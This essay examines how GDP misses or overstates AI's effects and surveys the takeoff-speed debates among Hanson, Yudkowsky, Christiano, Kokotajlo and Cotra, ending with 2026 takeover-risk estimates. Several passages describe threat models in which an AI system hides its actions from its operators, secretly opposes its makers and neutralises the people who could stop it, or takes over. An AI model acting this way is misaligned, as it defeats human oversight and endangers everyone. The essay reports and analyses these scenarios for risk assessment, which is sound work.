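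AI may be an even more extreme case. Economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimate that the American AI economy is growing by 2,000 percent a year, according to the newsletter Import AI, and ask why so little of this appears in GDP. Part of the reason is that the AI economy is still small, at about $250 billion in 2025. Falling prices are probably another reason. If an AI company does ten times as much work for its customers but charges a tenth as much for each task, its revenue is unchanged. To record any growth, statisticians have to estimate how much the product has improved, which is very hard when it changes every few months.

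GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. Korinek and colleagues put no value on people's use of AI there, such as help with a child's homework or a tax return. If people use AI for something they used to pay for, GDP can fall. A person who drafts a will with a free chatbot may be as well off as one who paid a lawyer $500, but only the lawyer's fee counts toward GDP.

Health could be the largest omission from GDP. Conversable Economist highlights Jones's suggestion that AI research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains could matter more than faster economic growth. GDP would include the price of the treatments but not the value of the extra years. If the treatments were cheap, even a historic improvement in health would barely affect GDP.

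GDP can also overstate the benefits of AI. MIT Sloan reports Acemoglu's warning that AI could make social media more manipulative and cyberattacks more sophisticated, so that GDP rises while people become worse off. If firms respond to AI-assisted attacks by spending an extra $100 billion on security services for their customers, those sales can raise GDP even if no one is safer than before.

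## Whether smooth past growth argues against a sudden jump

GDP may miss much of what AI does, but people still use past GDP growth to argue about how suddenly AI could change the world. World output has grown fairly smoothly through many major inventions. Some people therefore expect AI to transform the economy gradually, with years of warning, while others think past growth is a poor guide to the effects of machines that can outthink people.

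A sudden change can be fast, discontinuous or both. A discontinuity is a jump far ahead of what the earlier trend predicted. If world growth went from 3 to 6 percent overnight, the change would be discontinuous but not especially fast. Hyperbolic growth becomes fast without a discontinuity. If B = 1 and growth starts at 3 percent a year, it reaches 30 percent after 30 years and becomes infinite a little over three years later.

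*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares continuous but fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away. The post describes a model by Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and then far exceeds human ability within another year. Researchers call this kind of transition a "takeoff". Smooth past growth is at most a reason to doubt a discontinuous takeoff, because a smooth curve can also become extremely steep.

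### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the best-known argument on this subject. They argued in blog posts starting in 2008 and in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala collected the exchange, with later replies, in a book of more than 700 pages.

Hanson treated past growth as the best guide to the next big change. Farming and industry each made the economy grow far faster, so AI might do so too. But many people contributed to those changes, and their inventions spread, so no single inventor left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to do that. According to Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Yudkowsky thought this could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one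 starts counting.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than it seems. Hanson's series of growth regimes suggests that the next economy could double every week or two. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to outgrow the rest of the economy.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that human brains, which had hardly changed, had produced all past growth. He illustrated this with Moore's law, using a doubling time of a year and a half. If chip researchers thought a million times as fast as we do, he argued, it would be strange if they still needed a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. They would need about 47 seconds if thinking were the only thing that took time.

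Building factories and running experiments also take time, and Alexander accepts that inputs other than thinking would become the limit at such speeds. But the example shows that the doubling time in Moore's law depends on who does the research, so we can't assume it would stay the same with different researchers. Lucas made a similar point about economic policy.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky, focuses on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement becomes possible each time an AI system uses its thinking to make itself better at thinking. Yudkowsky proposed that people on each side of the debate write down explicit curves for this return and state which ones they think history has ruled out. He took human evolution as evidence that returns can be high. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between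 rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships.

Hanson answered that feedback loops are nothing new. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and together they usually produce exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A real explosion needs a loop much stronger than everything that dampens it, though anyone can derive growth to infinity by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out diminishing returns. Hanson also guessed that for an AI system to go from unimportant to able to take over the world in a week, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, its capability would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which is over 60 doublings, or one every two and a half hours.

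Hanson's reply is a strong objection to any argument that self-improvement must lead to an explosion. It is a weaker reason to expect no explosion, because past loops always included people, whose number and abilities grew slowly. Economists have since written down curves of the kind Yudkowsky wanted. In the software loop, growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, and the estimates don't yet favour either side.

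### Straight lines

A simpler argument for gradual change extrapolates from past trends without a theory of growth. American output per person has stayed close to a straight line on a log scale through two world wars and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Moore's law held for decades despite repeated predictions that physics would end it. Alexander once joked about the "Gods of the Straight Lines", who seem to return however hard anyone tries to get rid of them. If none of those events changed these trends, AI might not either.

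One objection is that whether growth looks like a straight line depends on the scale. GDP and transistor counts form straight lines on a ratio scale but curve steeply upwards on an ordinary one. In Philippon's additive model, productivity follows straight lines on an ordinary scale, which would flatten over time on a ratio scale. Hyperbolic growth also forms a straight line on a graph of 1/g against time, where g is the growth rate. That line falls by B every year and reaches zero at the blow-up date. Someone who extends a straight line could therefore predict steady growth, slowing growth or an explosion, depending on which graph they use.

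Whether past growth looks smooth also depends on which series is used. Alexander shows a chart of British GDP on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to find. But Bouscasse and colleagues found that English productivity grew much faster after 1810 than in earlier centuries.

Some straight-line trends also take more and more effort to maintain. Moore's law, for example, held only because the industry kept adding researchers. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Alexander quotes, describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next technology in time. World population growth followed an accelerating trend for thousands of years, but the acceleration stopped in the 1960s.

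Total output can also grow smoothly while parts of it jump. Suppose an economy has 100 equal sectors, and a discovery suddenly makes one of them ten times as productive. If the output of the other 99 stays the same, total output rises by only 9 percent, which would hardly show in yearly growth if the discovery took decades to spread. So steady GDP growth is quite good evidence that single inventions rarely move the whole economy, but weak evidence that the inventions arrived gradually.

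The same problem affects smooth trends in AI. Language models, including the GPT models that surprised people, have improved fairly steadily at predicting the next word of a text. But nobody could tell from a model's score on this task when models would become useful for a particular job. Alexander imagines an AI system whose intelligence triples every year. The year it goes from an IQ of 5 to 15, it produces a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, so someone who knew the trend could not have predicted the effect without also knowing which level of intelligence mattered.

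Extending trends in AI capabilities has recently led people to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. His own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026, published in March 2025, were too slow. Forecasters with excellent records also underestimated progress, and by more than AI experts did. This counts against relying on such trends, although progress can be faster than forecast and still be continuous.

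### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, turned the disagreement into a prediction about world output. He expected output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year period before the first two-year period in which it doubles. He called this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, about six times the current rate.

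Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI system, somebody will probably have built a very powerful one, and it will already have had large effects. Weaker AI would therefore transform the world earlier than AI would in a fast takeoff. Christiano described AI as another, faster step in long-running hyperbolic growth.

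If output follows a hyperbola with B = 1, it is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up date, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The four-year doubling runs from eight to four years before the blow-up, and the one-year doubling runs from two years to one year before it. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts, so this economy passes the test.

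For other values of B, output doubles whenever the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 2^B. A doubling that takes n years therefore starts n × 2^B/(2^B − 1) years before the blow-up and ends n/(2^B − 1) years before it. The four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling starts if

4/(2^B − 1) > 2^B/(2^B − 1),

which means that 2^B is below 4, and B below 2. At exactly 2, one doubling starts at the moment the other ends.

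| Feedback exponent B | Four-year doubling (years before blow-up) | One-year doubling (years before blow-up) | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 12.6 to 8.6 | 3.2 to 2.2 | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 8 to 4 | 2 to 1 | 2 years |
| 2 | 5.3 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 0.3 | none |
| 3 | 4.6 to 0.6 | 1.1 to 0.1 | they overlap |

Every estimate of B from the historical record is well below 2. If world output follows a curve with one of these values, it will pass the test and still reach infinity in the equation. Passing the test is therefore evidence against a discontinuity but not against an explosion.

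World output has nearly always passed a version of this test. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BCE and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, but none during the Industrial Revolution. Both exceptions fall in the era when farming spread, for which the data are little better than guesses.

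Hanson's next regime would probably fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If a new sector doubles every two weeks, it grows from 1 percent of the old economy's size to equal size in about three months, which leaves no time for the four-year doubling the test requires. The regime could pass only if the transition were very drawn out, as Hanson estimated the transition to industry was. So Hanson, the person best known for defending gradual change, had extrapolated past growth to what Christiano would count as a fast takeoff.

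An economy can also pass the test with very little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can fully replace people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and assumes AI output triples every year. If human output grows by 3 percent a year, total growth in successive years is about 4, 6, 11, 24, 53 and then just over 100 percent. Someone watching only total growth would see nothing unusual until about four years before output started doubling annually. Output doubles over four years first, but that doubling ends only about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the economy fails the test.

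### A trend that holds until the end

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long reply to Christiano's essay. The two then argued about it in an online chat, and they published both the reply and the chat. Yudkowsky expected the economy to fail the doubling test, but he objected even more to the idea that GDP would reveal what was coming. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI system killed everyone, with no period of 30 percent or 3,000 percent growth beforehand.

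He claims that GDP tends to return to its trend because it combines many separate activities. Regulations and habits hold most of them in place, so a jump in one has little effect on the total. But a sufficiently powerful AI system would not need customers or permits, so it could break from the trend, for example by building its own molecular machines. On this view, we should expect steady GDP growth before a catastrophe, so steady growth should not reassure us.

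Yudkowsky also argued that an earlier system can have most of a later one's technology without having much of its impact. Chimpanzees share at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were gliders, not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower than their first successful one. An AI system that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators may even do best to wait, whereas one that could hide everything could act.

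Regulation adds a further delay between an invention and its effect on GDP. Yudkowsky noted that scientists designed a coronavirus vaccine within days, and that getting permission to sell it took most of the remaining time. An AI system that designed vaccines in an hour instead of a day would add almost nothing to output. A company might also develop the technology for a truly self-driving car, and the same technology might end the world before regulators approved the car.

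Finally, Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement has a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small change to the reactor's design can make an enormous difference. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads on average to 0.999 new ones, it has died out after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, there are about 22 million neutrons by then.

The threshold argument is less convincing for economic growth than for neutrons. The growth equation has a similar threshold at B = 0, but little happens when an economy crosses it. If AI efficiency grows by 110 percent a year, raising B from −0.001 to 0.001 creates a blow-up about 900 years away, but the two paths are almost identical for the first decade. A chain reaction seems sudden because neutron generations are extremely short. Improving an AI system currently takes weeks or months, so crossing the threshold would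 cause a sudden change only if the feedback loop were already very fast or soon became much stronger.

The other premises don't depend on a particular growth equation, and the most important of them is the claim about precursors. Yudkowsky's examples show that a small technical step can have a huge effect, but not how often this happens, because he chose them to illustrate it. Christiano had many examples of gradual improvement, including computers, ships and chess programs. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this exchange of favourite analogies "reference class tennis".

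### Christiano's answers

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for being good at technology, so a small change could unlock abilities that had never been selected for. But AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so they would probably have already found any simple change that made a product ten times better. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once somebody noticed, but few companies make that mistake.

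He gave a similar explanation for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Individuals or small groups had built most earlier Go programs, and progress jumped when a large laboratory took up the problem. Christiano expected far fewer such jumps once companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, because rivals would already have tried the obvious improvements. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky about whether the AlphaGo jump was as large as it looked, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating it.

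Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from places where few people are investing. The Wright brothers' work accounted for a tiny share of all spending on transport, and a new kind of AI could come from an unfashionable approach within a trillion-dollar industry. This is possible, but it becomes less likely as more companies explore more approaches.

Christiano argued that AI would overtake human researchers at improving AI when it could do the work about as fast as they do. At that point AI might take a year to double in capability, then six months, then three. It would be odd for AI to contribute nothing until it could double its capability in ten seconds. If one system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier system could probably have done so in a month, and that slower explosion would have happened first.

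The argument assumes that people will use the earlier systems. Christiano conceded that if people refused to let AI speed up AI research and then changed their minds, a sudden takeoff would be very likely. He also assumed that people would be adding only modestly to output by the time machines could replace them completely. That is reasonable if AI and people can easily substitute for each other. But if the last tasks left to people are bottlenecks, people might still be limiting output heavily just before machines replace them, and replacing them would have a much larger effect.

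Christiano thought regulation was unlikely to hold AI back in every industry and every country. AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and at least some countries would probably allow it. Yudkowsky replied that nearly all rich countries restrict immigration and house-building in much the same way, so they might all obstruct AI too. Christiano concluded that this was an important part of their disagreement. Yudkowsky did not expect a company to produce a hugely profitable model without warning, even if it could produce a fatal one that way.

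Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because both expected ordinary trends to continue for a while, and if Yudkowsky's main prediction came true, no one would be alive to settle it. Christiano suggested that world output would very likely grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Such growth has not happened so far.

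They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI could win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. This result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figures as on Christiano's. Someone who had thought them equally credible should therefore have moved to two-to-one odds in Yudkowsky's favour. But Christiano had given only a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, and both systems failed to solve it.

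Investment has matched Christiano's expectations more closely than Yudkowsky's. Christiano predicted spending of hundreds of billions of dollars and a rush to build chips and data centres while the economy was still recognisable. Yudkowsky doubted that AI could earn enough to attract such sums, because he thought regulators would block most of the profitable uses. The current investment boom supports Christiano's view that the industry would be crowded, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump.

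### Other measures of a takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, had already argued against using economic growth as the measure in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He wrote that safety depends on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth of gross world product (GWP) requires AI with certain capabilities and then time for firms to adopt it. Losing control may require different capabilities and a different amount of time. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match.

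In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, companies need several years to deploy each new technology widely enough to affect gross world product. An AI system that secretly opposes its makers can succeed much faster, because it only has to neutralise the people who could stop it. The point of no return then comes before growth speeds up, even though the technologies that would have sped it up already exist.

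His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. But the Industrial Revolution began only around 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, as Christiano once put it, an equivalent of these conquests could come before economic growth accelerates.

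A commenter objected that growth was already high by historical standards in 1700. Roodman's series gives this some support, since world output grew about 0.04 percent a year from the year 1 to 1000 and about 0.2 percent a year from 1000 to 1820. Kokotajlo replied that he chose 1700 because things first seemed to be speeding up then, and that the point of no return had already passed. Even if the commenter was right, people at the time would have had little chance of recognising the acceleration from output alone.

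The example shows that power can shift before output does, but not that it usually will. According to Kokotajlo's later report, Christiano answered that companies can develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier products, so AI products could raise growth in the months or years before much better systems arrive. This is plausible for software but less so for anything that needs new factories or permits.

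Kokotajlo would judge the speed of a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, such as whether smaller accidents give warning, whether people take the risk seriously, and whether one AI system or many hold most of the power. These conditions are harder to measure than GWP, but more relevant to how much time people will have to react.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields in 2028, the measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year then brings. In a fast takeoff, AI software improves enormously within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries of physical progress follow in months, weeks or even days. In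 a slow takeoff, AI also has to automate the production of chips and robots, so the change takes years and is visible earlier. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect no takeoff at all and think AI will perhaps only keep growth at its usual 2 percent.

This measure avoids some problems with GWP, which rises much less than technology improves if AI makes only some goods almost free. But physical technology also lags behind software in Cotra's fast case, so the measure would give little warning of the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky worries about most.

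### Where the disputants stand now

Alexander reported in 2022 that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that world output would pass the doubling test fell by about 4 points after the debate, to 69 percent.

He has since become much more alarmed about the near future. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, saying that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In a lecture in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

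A few days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that "looks smooth".

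Christiano was talking there about how well the world would cope, and he did not withdraw his argument about continuous progress. But his short timeline would make the doubling test hard to pass. At the current growth rate of about 3 percent a year, world output would be only 9 percent larger after three years, so it would have to grow by 83 percent in the fourth to complete a four-year doubling. If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon made output double annually, there would probably be no four-year doubling first. A four-year doubling could still come first if superintelligence took several years to affect most industries, but then the AI systems that Christiano fears would exist before growth had sped up much, as Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky expected.

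Kokotajlo still expects a fast takeoff. In an earlier discussion he gave it a 70 percent chance as he understands the term, and about 85 percent if the doubling test defines it. In a debate with Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he said there was a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, put the chance at about 20 percent. Both thought even Erdil's figure was high enough to require a serious plan.
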